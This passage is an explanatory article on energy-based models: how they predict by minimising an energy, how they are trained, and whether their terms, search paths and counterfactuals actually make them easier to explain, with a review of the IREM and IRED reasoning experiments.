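# Energy-based models and explainable AI: inference by minimisation, and whether it makes models easier to understand

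## Energy-based models and what counts as an explanation

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number, called the energy, to every combination of values of its variables. The lower the energy, the better the values fit together. To make a prediction, a program holds the known variables fixed and searches for values of the unknown ones that lower the energy. A conventional neural network instead computes its answer from the input in one fixed sequence of operations, without searching, which is usually called feed-forward prediction.

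Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to give people an understandable account of what a model does and why. Advocates of energy-based models argue that the energy form makes this easier: people can read its terms and recombine its parts, its answers come with a score, and the search for an answer leaves intermediate states to inspect. Whether they are right depends on what an energy is and on what an explanation has to do, and neither is obvious. (The abbreviation "EBM" also stands for the explainable boosting machine, an additive model built from small decision trees. The two methods are unrelated.)

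### The energy of an answer

Write x for the input, y for a candidate answer and E(x, y) for the energy of the pair. The prediction is the candidate with the lowest energy:

ŷ = argmin_y E(x, y)

*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006), which set out the framework, takes image labelling as its first example. There x is the pixels of a picture and y is one of six labels: animal, human figure, airplane, truck, car or "none of the above". A program computes the energy of each label and picks the label with the lowest. But y can also be a whole English sentence, or a label for every pixel in a picture of a cell, where the nuclear membrane has to enclose a nucleus. No program can try every candidate in those cases, so it has to search, and the search may return an answer that does not have the lowest energy.

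Energy-based models score pairs of x and y, rather than computing y directly from x, because some inputs have several good answers. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and "the cat ate the" can continue with "mouse" or "bird". A function from x to y returns only one value, whereas an energy can be low for both answers. The same energy can also be used to rank two answers, or to flag an answer whose energy exceeds some threshold. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that, with an energy over many variables, a user can fix any subset of them and search over the rest without training anything new.

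### From energies to probabilities

An energy is not a probability, but a standard formula, the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, turns one into the other:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y exp(−E(x, y))

For continuous answers, an integral replaces the sum. Z(x) is called the partition function, a name borrowed from statistical physics, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model has three labels and gives a picture the energies 1 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 4 for "airplane". The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, their sum Z is 0.522, and the probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

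Now add 100 to all three energies. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, Z shrinks with them, and the probabilities stay where they were. Only relative differences in energy matter, as Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, puts it. The formula makes this exact, since Z cancels when one compares two answers to the same input:

log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x) = E(x, y₂) − E(x, y₁)

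Adding the same constant to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an energy of 3.2 means nothing by itself. In a model of y given x, the constant can also differ from one input to the next, because E(x, y) + c(x) gives the same probabilities as E(x, y) for any function c. Unless training fixes the scale across inputs, a lower energy on one picture than on another doesn't show that the model's answer to the first is more secure. LeCun and colleagues add that energies come in arbitrary units, which may differ between two separately trained models. The only consistent solution they see is to convert energies into probabilities, which requires Z.

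Z is usually the hard part to compute, because the sum has one term for every possible answer. Fifty positions with ten possible labels each make 10⁵⁰ terms, and a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or roughly 10²³⁶. Some models allow a shortcut. If the energy of a label sequence is a sum of terms for single labels and neighbouring pairs, dynamic programming (which reuses partial sums) computes the exact Z for the fifty positions in about 5,000 steps. LeCun and colleagues sort models by this difficulty into five grades, from "trivial", where there are few answers, to "intractable", where even good approximations fail and only sampling is left. A deep network over a large space of answers is usually among the harder cases. For some energies the integral does not converge, so the model defines no probabilities.

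Prediction doesn't require knowing the normalising constant Z(x). For a given x, Z(x) is the same for every candidate y, so the y with the lowest energy also has the highest probability. Training is harder to do without Z(x).

### Training by contrast

Training adjusts the parameters θ of the energy function until right answers have lower energy than wrong ones. Lowering the energy of the training examples is not enough, because a flexible enough model can do that by giving every configuration the same low energy. LeCun and colleagues call this a collapsed solution, and it can't be used for prediction because no answer has lower energy than any other. Most energy functions can collapse in this way. The squared error of ordinary regression, ½‖y − f(x)‖², does not, because moving its lowest point towards the right answer automatically raises the energy of answers further away.

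Training therefore has to be contrastive: it lowers the energy of observed data and raises the energy of competing configurations. For maximum likelihood, the standard statistical criterion, the gradient of the loss L shows both halves:

∇_θ L = (average of ∇_θ E over the data) − (average of ∇_θ E over samples from the model)

Stepping against this gradient lowers the energy where the data are and raises it where the model's probability is currently concentrated. The second average needs samples from the model, which take a lot of computation to draw. Much of the literature on training is about substitutes that take less.

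- Contrastive divergence starts from training examples, takes a few random steps guided by the current energy, and raises the energy wherever those steps end.
- Pseudolikelihood trains the model to predict each variable from all the others, so that the sum runs over the values of one variable at a time.
- Score matching fits the slope of the energy instead of its height, and Z drops out because it is constant over configurations.

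Margin methods don't use probabilities. The hinge loss, for instance, is max(0, m + E(x, y) − E(x, ȳ)), where y is the correct answer, ȳ is the wrong answer with the lowest energy, and m is the margin. It stops pushing the two energies apart once E(x, ȳ) exceeds E(x, y) by at least m.

The choice of training method determines what an energy difference means in the trained model. The difference estimates a log ratio of probabilities after maximum likelihood training but not, as LeCun and colleagues warn, after training with a hinge loss, although the hinge-loss model may pick answers just as well. The methods also differ in where they shape the energy. Contrastive divergence and score matching raise it only close to the data, so a spurious region of low energy can survive far from every data point, as Dai and Du illustrate with a two-dimensional example. Someone who takes low energy as a sign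 of a good fit would be wrong about every point in that region.

### Where the framework came from

The idea came into machine learning from physics. In a Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, each unit takes the value −1 or +1 and symmetric connections join the units. Its energy is

E(x) = −½ xᵀWx − bᵀx

where x lists the states of the units, W holds the connection weights and b holds a bias for each unit. A positive weight between two units lowers the energy when they agree, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ. Hopfield and David Tank soon wrote energies of this kind by hand to solve puzzles. The Boltzmann machine, which Geoffrey Hinton and others developed in the same decade, uses the same energy but updates its units at random, with odds that depend on the energy difference between the two states of a unit. Over a long run the network visits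 each state with probability proportional to exp(−E), which is the Gibbs formula again.

The phrase "energy-based model" dates from 2003. Yann LeCun's group at New York University, CBLL, began its own work in September of that year, according to its project page, *Energy-Based Models*. That work led to the 2006 tutorial, which brought several separately developed methods under one definition, including conditional random fields (which label sequences) and the graph transformer networks behind a commercial system for reading bank checks. It treated probabilistic models as a special case, with one particular loss and a Z that has to be finite. The tutorial argues that the framework gives engineers more freedom in design because, without the need to normalise, they can choose almost any energy function and many kinds of loss. Its conclusion does not include explanation in its list of the main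 ideas.

Dai and Du carry the unification much further, treating classifiers, diffusion models (which generate images by removing noise step by step) and autoregressive models (which generate text one token at a time) as energy-based. These models differ in their energy, inference procedure and learning method. The unification is elegant, but if a logistic regression with four inputs and a large language model both have an energy, having one cannot be what makes a model understandable. Any advantage has to come from something more specific, such as the terms in the energy, the variables it ranges over or the way the program searches.

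### What an explanation has to do

An explanation of a model's output describes, in terms a person can follow, what in the input and the model's computation led to that output. It is about the model rather than the world, so a correct theory of a disease does not explain why a program diagnosed it.

There are two ways to get such an account. One is to build a model that people can read in the first place. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this route wherever the stakes are high. She says that what makes a model readable varies by field, but is usually a constraint on the model's form, such as few terms, effects that add up, or an output that can only rise as some input rises. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS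 takes more than 130 inputs, but a model with three if-then rules that use only age and the number of past crimes is about as accurate.

The other way is to leave the model as it is and add an explanation afterwards, often by training a surrogate, a second and simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that a surrogate that matched the original completely would make the original unnecessary, so any useful surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even when a surrogate's outputs match, it can misdescribe how the original produces them. Suppose a model predicts arrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that does use race could copy the predictions quite well. A judge who relied on that surrogate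 would wrongly conclude that the model predicted a person's arrest because he is black.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. They imagine a system that highlights words as the reasons for its answer, but picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlights look sensible only when the answer is correct, even though they have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor better human decisions can measure faithfulness. Better tests change the input, for example by erasing the words an explanation marks as important and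 checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests everywhere, and they ask researchers to report degrees of faithfulness, by task or by region of the input space, rather than a yes or no.

The two papers disagree about models that are readable by design. Rudin argues that such models come with their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise". Attention weights, which show how strongly a language model draws on each word, are a precedent for their caution. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view.

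Jacovi and Goldberg's caution is the better guide for energy-based models. If an energy is a short sum of costs, the model does evaluate those costs, so reading them gives a faithful description of the energy. But the answer depends on both the energy and the search, and Dai and Du note that for most energies of practical interest, where the search starts can significantly affect where it ends. It is therefore sometimes false that the model returned an answer because it breaks the fewest rules, even when every rule is visible.

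"Plausible" has a second sense when applied to counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led the model to a different, specified output. For example, if a bank's model refused a loan, the explanation might be the same application with an income high enough for approval. A counterfactual explanation is plausible if it resembles real data. Changing the applicant's age to a negative number might well get the loan approved, but it would be implausible and nobody could use that information.

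### The claims to be tested

The case that energy-based models are explainable rests on five claims. Each is comparative, so it counts for little if an ordinary network of similar accuracy does equally well with the explanation methods already available for it.

1. *People can read the terms of an energy as rules.* If the energy is a sum of small costs, the costs that an answer incurs show which requirements it meets and which it breaks. The claim needs an energy with terms of that kind. A deep network that maps the whole pair (x, y) to one number offers nothing comparable to read.

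2. *Energies combine, and the result traces back to its parts.* Dai and Du present the addition of separately trained energies as a principled way to join learned models without retraining. That is a claim about what the combined model can do. As a claim about explanation it needs something extra, namely that each part's share of the total means something, and the arbitrary units of energy put that in doubt from the start.

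3. *People can query concepts.* An energy over inputs, answers and concepts with human names, such as "striped" or "has wings", would let a user fix any of these and search for the others. The variable called "striped" must then actually respond to stripes.

4. *The energy value and the descent path show how far to trust an answer.* The descent path is the sequence of intermediate states that the search visits while it lowers the energy. For the value to work as a gauge, energies have to be comparable from one input to the next, and the formula for p(y | x) does not make them so. For the path to work, its shape has to differ between right and wrong answers.

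5. *Gradients and counterfactuals mean more in an energy-based model.* A model that has learned to give real data low energy has picked up something about what inputs look like, so changes that follow its slope should look realistic. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, start from a complaint about earlier methods, which mostly relied on a surrogate to learn what realistic data look like. The counterfactuals then looked realistic because of the surrogate, whatever the model itself had learned. Their own method uses only properties of the model under explanation, including an energy derived from it, and produces counterfactuals that are "only as plausible as the model permits". If the model has a poor grasp of its data, a faithful counterfactual will look strange, and a user who wanted a convincing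 picture will be disappointed.

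## Prediction by minimising an energy, compared with a single forward pass

If the task is to find a number y whose square is x, there are two right answers for x = 1, +1 and −1. If the training data contain both equally often, a network trained with squared error has an average loss of ½(f − 1)² + ½(f + 1)² at x = 1, where f is its output. That equals f² + 1, which is smallest at f = 0. So the network learns to output the mean of the two right answers, 0, which is wrong.

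An energy can state the requirement itself:

E(x, y) = (y² − x)²

This is zero at both roots and positive everywhere else. The usual way to search for a low value is gradient descent.

### Descent step by step

1. Choose an initial guess for y, often at random.
2. Compute the energy of the guess and its gradient with respect to y. The input x and the model's parameters stay fixed. (Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the parameters.)
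3. Move y a little against the gradient: y ← y − η ∇_y E(x, y), where η is the step size.
4. Repeat until the energy stops changing, the gradient is close to zero, or the program has used up its steps.

In the example, the gradient is 4y(y² − x). With x = 1, a step size of 0.1 and a first guess of 0.5, the descent runs as follows.

| Step | y | Energy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | −1.50 |
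| 1 | 0.65 | 0.33 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.13 | −1.15 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.03 | −0.59 |

Three more steps bring y to 0.999. A start at −0.5 follows the mirror image of this path to −1.

Descent that starts at exactly 0 never moves, because the gradient there is zero. The energy at 0 is 1, higher than anywhere in the table, and the point is the top of a hump between two valleys. A stopping rule that checks only whether the energy or the answer has stopped changing would still accept it. A random start will almost never be exactly 0, but descent from a nearby point is slow. From 0.001, it takes about 19 steps to get past 0.5.

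### What descent guarantees

Suppose y moves continuously down the slope, so that dy/dt = −∇_y E. By the chain rule,

dE/dt = ∇_y E · dy/dt = −‖∇_y E‖² ≤ 0

The energy never rises, and it keeps falling until the gradient is zero. This holds for any differentiable energy, provided that time is continuous, the input and parameters stay fixed, and there is no noise.

Real programs take finite steps, which can overshoot. With a step size of 0.5, the first update moves y from 0.5 to 1.25 and lowers the energy to 0.32, but the second moves it to −0.16, where the energy is 0.95. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L as y moves, no step size below 2/L can raise the energy. Near either root L is about 8, so the limit there is about 0.25. For a deep network L is usually unknown, so engineers tune the step size by trial and error or have the program check each step.

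The guarantee applies only to the energy. The search may not reach the lowest energy, or even a valley, and the answer may not improve. Suppose only the positive root were correct and the search started at −0.5. The energy would fall at every step while y moved from 1.5 away from the right answer to 2 away. Descent produces a steadily falling energy curve on good and bad energies alike, so the curve alone is no evidence that the answer is right.

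### Noise, and answers that cannot change gradually

Noise gets a search off the hump. Langevin dynamics adds a random kick to each descent step:

y ← y − η ∇_y E(x, y) + √(2η) ξ

Here ξ is a new draw from the standard normal distribution at each step. With η = 0.1, the noise typically shifts the value by about 0.45, so a run that starts at 0 moves away on the first step and is equally likely to go in either direction.

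The noise also changes what the program computes. As the step size shrinks, the distribution of states visited in a long run approaches the Gibbs distribution exp(−E)/Z, so the program samples from this distribution instead of settling at a minimum. For the square-root energy, the distribution has equal peaks at +1 and −1, but its density at 0 is still 37% of the peak value. Multiplying the energy by 10 reduces this to about 0.005%. The sampler then rarely crosses from one root to the other, and a run that starts on the positive side may only ever return +1.

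At a finite step size, the samples are slightly inaccurate. The Metropolis–Hastings rule corrects this error without needing Z by accepting or rejecting each move at random, with a probability that depends on the energy difference. Dai and Du note that many methods for training energy-based models omit this correction and run a fixed number of steps.

Gradients are of no direct use when y is a label or a Sudoku digit, which can't change by a small amount. Gibbs sampling handles such variables directly. It picks one variable, holds the others fixed, and redraws it with the probabilities that the energy implies. Only the terms that contain that variable matter, so a single update is cheap. In a Boltzmann machine with weights w and biases b, unit i takes the value +1 with probability

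1 / (1 + exp(−2(Σ_j w_ij x_j + b_i)))

If two units with no biases are connected by a weight of 1 and one is at +1, Gibbs sampling sets the other to +1 with probability 0.88. With a weight of 5, it sets a unit to the opposite of its neighbour only about once in 22,000 updates. The pair has two lowest-energy states, both units at +1 and both at −1, and the sampler can move between them only through a state where the units disagree. With the larger weight, a Gibbs run will therefore stay for a very long time in whichever of the two it reaches first.

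The alternative is to treat the answer as continuous. Dai and Du describe models that let a yes-or-no label take any value between 0 and 1, minimise the energy by gradient descent, and round the result. Rounding can raise the energy again, since a low-energy point between the labels may have no low-energy label near it.

### What a forward pass does differently

A forward pass takes the same amount of computation for every input. Each descent step evaluates the energy and then runs a backward pass to compute the gradient, so fifty steps take roughly as much computation as a hundred forward passes through a network of the same size. However, a program can search for longer on hard inputs without retraining.

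The problem with the two roots is a weaker argument for energies than it looks. The network output 0 because it was trained with squared error. If it had output probabilities for "positive root" and "negative root", it would have correctly given each 50%. The difficulty returns when an answer has many parts. Suppose two cells of a puzzle can hold either 1 and 2 or 2 and 1. A network that outputs separate probabilities for each cell will give each digit 50% in each cell, so filling in the cells independently produces an invalid pair half the time. An energy scores the whole answer, so it can rule out the invalid pairs. So can a network that fills in the cells one after another, basing each choice on the earlier ones.

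An ordinary forward pass returns the same answer every time, whereas descent on the square-root energy returns whichever root is on the same side of zero as the first guess. This is useful to someone who wants several answers and can run the search repeatedly, but it complicates explanation. Nothing in x or in the energy determines whether the answer is +1 or −1, so a complete account of why the model answered +1 has to include the random number it started from.

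Energy-based models can fail in more ways than feed-forward networks, whose errors come only from the function they compute. An energy-based model can be wrong because a wrong answer has the lowest energy or because the search missed a better answer. Someone who knows the right answer can often tell which by comparing its energy with that of the answer the program returned. If the right answer has lower energy, the search failed to find it. If it has higher energy, the energy function is wrong, and searching longer won't help. This comparison, which isn't possible with a single forward pass, helps engineers examining errors but not users who don't yet know the right answer.

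### Is it easier to learn to check than to solve?

Although the search so far looks computationally demanding and somewhat unreliable, *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an argument from complexity theory for expecting it to predict better. An energy function that is lowest at the right answer can check a candidate answer, whereas a feed-forward network has to find the answer itself. For some problems checking takes far less computation than finding, so the energy function should be easier to learn.

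Their example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables, some of them negated. The task is to set the variables so that every clause has at least one part that comes out true. The energy of an assignment is the number of clauses it breaks:

E(x, y) = Σ_k e_k(x, y), where e_k = 0 if y satisfies clause k and 1 if it does not

A program can check a proposed solution to a satisfiability problem in one pass through the clauses. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture, the worst-case time to solve the problem grows exponentially with its size, whatever the method. If so, a feed-forward solver would have to be exponentially large, while a checker stays small. Du and colleagues conclude that generalising to larger problems only requires the checker's computation to grow polynomially, which existing architectures can manage.

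The argument holds only if checking an answer takes less work than finding one, and for many tasks it doesn't. Checking a sum, for example, takes as much work as adding. Checking can also be harder than it seems. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), which rests on the same principle, gives the example of a maze, where verifying a path is easier than discovering one. That is true if any path will do, but if the task is to find the shortest path, tracing a proposed route doesn't show that no shorter one exists.

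A function that takes little compute may still be hard to learn. Du and colleagues wrote the 3-SAT energy by hand, so their argument shows that a small neural network could represent a checker, but not that training would find one. There is some evidence that it can. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies models that score the responses of language models, including a kind whose score comes from a language model that could also write responses. It proves that models of this kind can learn to verify without learning to generate. In an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network once, the models learned to verify cycles accurately but still could not generate them. This supports the premise, but it also suggests that a good checker may not help to find a solution.

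The biggest gap in the argument is that an energy can be quick to evaluate but slow to minimise. For example, a lock with a six-digit code could have an energy of 0 for the right code and 1 for every other. Checking a code is instant, but finding the right one can take a million tries, because the energy of a wrong code doesn't indicate which digit to change. The 3-SAT energy is more informative, but it takes only whole-number values, so it has no gradient to follow. Minimising it to zero is the same as solving the 3-SAT problem, so if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no search method can avoid taking exponential time in the worst case.

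Du and colleagues accept this. They write that finding the minimum would in principle take a similar amount of computation, and that a feed-forward network run repeatedly would need no more parameters than the energy. They object to such a network on practical grounds, because it would have to run an exponential number of times and training through that many repetitions is unstable. An energy, they argue, can be trained with a short, inexact search and then used with a longer one. That is a sensible engineering proposal, but the complexity theory no longer supports it. At most, the theory supports repeated computation over a single pass. Experiments would have to show whether the repeated computation should be descent on an energy.

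### IREM: learning an energy by where descent ends

Du and colleagues call their method Iterative Reasoning as Energy Minimization (IREM). In training, a program starts from random noise, takes five descent steps on the current energy, and measures the squared distance between the result and the right answer. It then adjusts the energy's parameters to reduce that distance. Calculating the adjustment requires differentiating through the descent steps, which needs second derivatives of the energy. Differentiating through only the last step cut memory use to about a third without reducing accuracy.

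As Dai and Du point out, this loss evaluates an energy function by where five steps of descent end up. It sets no target for the energy of any answer, so IREM is not trained as a checker, whatever the motivation. Du and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a smooth energy landscape, though they found that the energy tended to rise with distance from the right answer on their numerical tasks.

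The loss also assumes that each problem has one right answer. If a model is trained with this loss on the square-root problem, using random starts that are independent of the target, the loss is again lowest when every descent ends at 0, so switching from a function to an energy does not by itself remove the averaging.

The experiments compared IREM with networks that had about the same number of parameters. One computed its answer in a single pass, and the others applied a network repeatedly without an energy. The graph models were trained on graphs of up to ten nodes and then tested on graphs of fifteen. The numerical tasks used vectors of 400 numbers or 20 by 20 matrices, and the harder tests used larger values or matrices that are more difficult to invert accurately. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

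| Task | Single pass, familiar | IREM, familiar | Single pass, harder | Best repeated network, harder | IREM, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying edge values | 0.3016 | 0.0019 | 0.3124 | 0.3113 | 0.0019 |
| Connected components | 0.1796 | 0.1424 | 0.3460 | 0.2766 | 0.2171 |
| Shortest path | 0.1233 | 0.0274 | 1.4089 | 0.1083 | 0.0464 |
| Addition | 0.0448 | 0.0003 | 0.7029 | 0.1577 | 0.0021 |
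| Matrix completion | 0.0203 | 0.0183 | 0.2720 | 0.2102 | 0.2074 |
| Matrix inverse | 0.0112 | 0.0108 | 0.2150 | 0.2123 | 0.2083 |

IREM has the lowest error on every task, but its lead varies widely. Its error is more than 300 times smaller than that of the single forward pass on harder additions, but only 3% smaller on harder matrix inverses.

IREM's biggest leads are on the easiest tasks, which is suspicious. In the edge-copying task, a network has to repeat the numbers on the edges of a graph. These are uniform between −1 and 1, so always guessing 0 would give a mean squared error of 0.333, and the single-pass network, at 0.30, had learned almost nothing. This is probably because of its design. The rival networks had to compress the edge values into 128 numbers per node and reconstruct each edge from its two ends, whereas IREM attaches its candidate answer to the edges, beside the values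 it has to match. Addition has a similar bottleneck, since 800 input numbers have to pass through layers of 512 units. Du and colleagues mention both limits and say that they force a network to work in several rounds. One could equally argue that a wider network would have added the numbers in a single pass. The comparison also equalises parameters but not computation, because IREM takes many steps per answer.

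There is better evidence that longer searches help. On shortest paths, the five-step model kept working on graphs of 30 nodes when it ran for longer, but a recurrent network did not. When removing noise from photographs, IREM matched existing methods at the noise levels it had trained on. At a much higher noise level, it scored 23.43 decibels against 18.62 for the next-best method (higher is better), and it kept improving for up to 100 steps.

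Longer descent may not help, however. An energy trained on five steps may have its minimum somewhere other than the point those steps reach, and continuing then makes the answer worse. To make this less likely, Du and colleagues started some training descents from the end points of earlier ones, which reduced the error on shortest paths from 0.049 to 0.029.

None of the six tasks is 3-SAT, and most of them have fast textbook algorithms, so the experiments don't test the case the theoretical argument depends on. The paper also reports that IREM handles discrete answers poorly, gains little on problems with short answers, and takes a lot of compute to train.

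### IRED: from smooth landscapes to sharp ones

Two years later, Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, tried to reduce the amount of computation needed for training and make the search easier. They note in a footnote that 3-SAT, the problem that had motivated the approach, has steep minima surrounded by flat regions, which is close to the worst case for gradient descent.

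Their method, IRED, learns ten energies for each task. The early ones are smooth and easy to descend, and the later ones are sharp and precise. To train the energy at level k, a program takes the right answer y, adds noise ε of strength σ_k, and adjusts the energy so that its gradient matches the noise:

L = ‖∇_y E_k(x, √(1 − σ_k²) y + σ_k ε) − ε‖²

Descending the trained energy then removes the noise. Diffusion models train in the same way. The loss uses only the gradient at one point, so training doesn't require differentiating through a whole search.

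As with score matching, correct slopes near the right answer do not make it the lowest point overall. IRED therefore adds a contrastive loss, which compares the energy E⁺ of the right answer with the energy E⁻ of a corrupted one:

L = −log( exp(−E⁺) / (exp(−E⁺) + exp(−E⁻)) )

A follow-up, *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (2025), trains on gradients too and adds a contrastive loss for the same reason.

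To predict, the program starts from noise, takes several steps on the smoothest of ten energy functions, then rescales the result and passes it to the next function. It discards any step that would raise the energy, so the energy never rises within a stage. The function changes between stages, so the ten stages do not form one continuous descent.

The clearest gains were on Sudoku. The models trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, and the harder test used puzzles with 17 to 34.

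| Method | Standard puzzles solved | Harder puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| IRED | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Recurrent relational network | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| IREM | 93.5% | 24.6% |
| Diffusion model | 66.1% | 10.3% |
| SAT-Net (a network with a built-in logic solver) | 98.3% | 3.2% |

In the table, a network without an energy did slightly better than IRED on familiar puzzles and much worse on hard ones. The table includes no single-pass network, so it compares kinds of repeated computation and does not show that search beats a forward pass.

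Du and colleagues removed components to see where the gain came from. Using the ten landscapes with the noisy updates of a diffusion model solved 35.0% of the hard puzzles. Switching to plain gradient descent raised that to 45.1%, taking several steps per landscape raised it to 59.7%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 62.1%, so most of the improvement came from better search. The contrastive loss mattered more for choosing the first move of a shortest path, where it raised accuracy on larger graphs from 87.9% to 91.9%. Matrix inversion improved little. Quadrupling the number of steps reduced IRED's error on the harder matrices only from 0.2110 to 0.2063, compared with 0.2083 for IREM.

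In some of IRED's Sudoku failures, the model gave an invalid board lower energy than the true solution, so the search was not always the cause.

### How later models changed the method

Equilibrium Matching, an image-generation method that Dai and Du describe, returns to a single landscape. It mixes a data point with noise in random proportions and trains a model to produce updates that shrink to zero as the noise disappears. The model doesn't take the noise level as an input, so it needs no schedule of levels, and descent should slow down by itself near realistic data. Only one variant defines an energy, while the other learns the updates directly, and these updates need not be the gradient of any function.

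*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) searches over hidden states rather than answers. The energy scores a hidden state, descent changes that state, and a decoder turns the result into an answer. This avoids the problem with discrete digits, but a person can no longer read the intermediate states as draft answers without the decoder. Each update includes some noise. Training varies the step size and the number of steps so that the energy does not depend on one schedule, and it penalises the model for settling on a wrong answer.

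They also address the averaging problem. When a puzzle has several solutions, training every descent towards the same one makes the others less likely to be found. Their program runs several descents in parallel and trains the one that comes closest to a valid solution, using that solution as its target. They tested this on a chess puzzle in which some queens are already on the board and the rest must be added so that none of the eight attacks another. With this training, every board was valid, compared with 65.4% of single runs without it, and 20 runs found about 98% of the distinct solutions they could have found, up from 76%.

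The drawback is that training again differentiates through the descent steps, as in IREM but not in IRED. This requires second derivatives, and Chen and colleagues wrote custom GPU code to make computing them practical.

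## Where feed-forward networks and energy minimisation coincide

Anyone can rewrite a feed-forward network as an energy minimiser. If the network computes f(x), define

E(x, y) = ½‖y − f(x)‖²

The energy is lowest at y = f(x), the network's output. Its gradient with respect to y is y − f(x), so gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches that point in one step from any start. Rewriting the network as an energy function doesn't make f any easier to follow. The search for the minimum might still be easier to explain than a forward pass, but the two kinds of inference also overlap a good deal in how they reach an answer.

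### Descent as a network with repeated layers

With a step size of 0.1, one descent step on the square-root energy computes

y ← y + 0.4y(x − y²)

A program that takes six steps from 0.5 applies this formula six times, ending with y at 0.999 when x is 1. This program is a six-layer feed-forward network in which every layer has the same weights, reads the input x again, and adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Adding corrections is normal in deep networks, including transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Each correction here is a gradient, which a layer can compute like any other formula.

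The energy does restrict what the layers can be. Suppose a layer adds g(z) to a state z. If g is the downhill gradient of some energy, then

∂g_i/∂z_j = ∂g_j/∂z_i

because the order of differentiation makes no difference to a second derivative. So if a small change in one unit pushes a second unit up, the same change in the second must push the first up equally. Most layers break this rule. For example, the update g(z₁, z₂) = (−z₂, z₁), applied in very small steps, carries the state round a circle and back to where it began. No energy can fall all the way round a circle.

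Dai and Du use this condition to compare energy-based models with deep equilibrium models. A deep equilibrium model outputs a state that its layer leaves unchanged, z* = f(z*, x), as if the layer had been applied infinitely many times. If f is a descent step, its fixed points are exactly the stationary points of the energy. A general f may have no fixed point, or several. Dai and Du add that the equilibrium of a general layer is not the minimum of any energy, which is slightly too strong, because ‖f(z, x) − z‖² is zero at every fixed point and positive elsewhere. But applying f repeatedly may increase this quantity, so it would not describe the steps the network takes towards a fixed point.

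### Letting a trained network do the search

A search starts again from nothing for every input. Amortised inference avoids the repetition by training a second network to output low-energy answers directly, so that the cost of searching is paid once, during training. In the version that Dai and Du describe, the second network defines a distribution q over answers, and training lowers

(average energy of answers drawn from q) − (entropy of q)

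The first part favours low energies, and the second keeps q from putting all its probability on one answer. In the earlier example, where "car", "truck" and "airplane" have energies 1, 2 and 4, a network that always answers "car" scores 1. The lowest possible score is 0.651, which a network reaches only if it outputs the Gibbs probabilities. Training doesn't need the partition function, because it only shifts every score by the same amount.

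When q is too simple to match the Gibbs distribution, this objective has a known tendency to make q drop some of the good answers. On the square-root problem, for example, q might only ever return +1. Dai and Du suggest using the network's output as the starting point for a short search, or as a proposal that the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects.

Amortisation matters for explanation because the energy may no longer take part in producing the answer. If the second network replaces the search completely, a list of the terms in the energy describes what the network was trained to approximate, and won't show whether the network has departed from it on a particular input. Rudin's complaint about surrogates applies here with the roles reversed, since the model that gives the answers is imitating the readable one.

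Sometimes a network needs hardly any search and no second network. In *Feedforward Initialization for Fast Inference of Deep Generative Networks is Biologically Plausible*, Bengio, Scellier and colleagues (2016) studied layered networks of the Hopfield and Boltzmann kind, where each layer receives signals from the layers below and above. Earlier experiments had suggested that the time such networks take to settle scales poorly with the number of layers. They settle at a stationary point, where each unit's value is a weighted average of what the signals from below and from above predict for it. A forward pass uses only the signals from below. If the two predictions agree, their average equals the prediction from below, so the forward pass already gives the stationary point.

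Write f for the upward computation and g for the downward one. The condition for layer k is

h_k = g(f(h_k))

The layer above must hold enough information to reconstruct the layer below. Bengio and colleagues point out that some existing training methods already push networks towards this. For instance, one-step contrastive divergence stops changing the weights of a restricted Boltzmann machine once the downward connections reconstruct the input perfectly.

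The better the condition holds, the shorter the descent path, which speeds up inference but leaves fewer steps to inspect for an explanation. Eventually the search consists of a forward pass and a few negligible corrections. Nearly all the computation is then in the forward pass, which is as hard to follow as that of any other feed-forward network.

### Alternating the two

In *Towards training digitally-tied analog blocks via hybrid gradient computation*, Nest and Ernoult (2024) built networks that alternate feed-forward blocks with energy blocks, to suit hardware that combines analogue and digital circuits. Some analogue circuits settle physically into a low-energy state and use very little power, but digital circuits still have to handle operations such as normalisation.

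In their design, a feed-forward block passes a vector x to an energy block, which settles at the state s that minimises

E(s) = G(s) − sᵀx + U(s)

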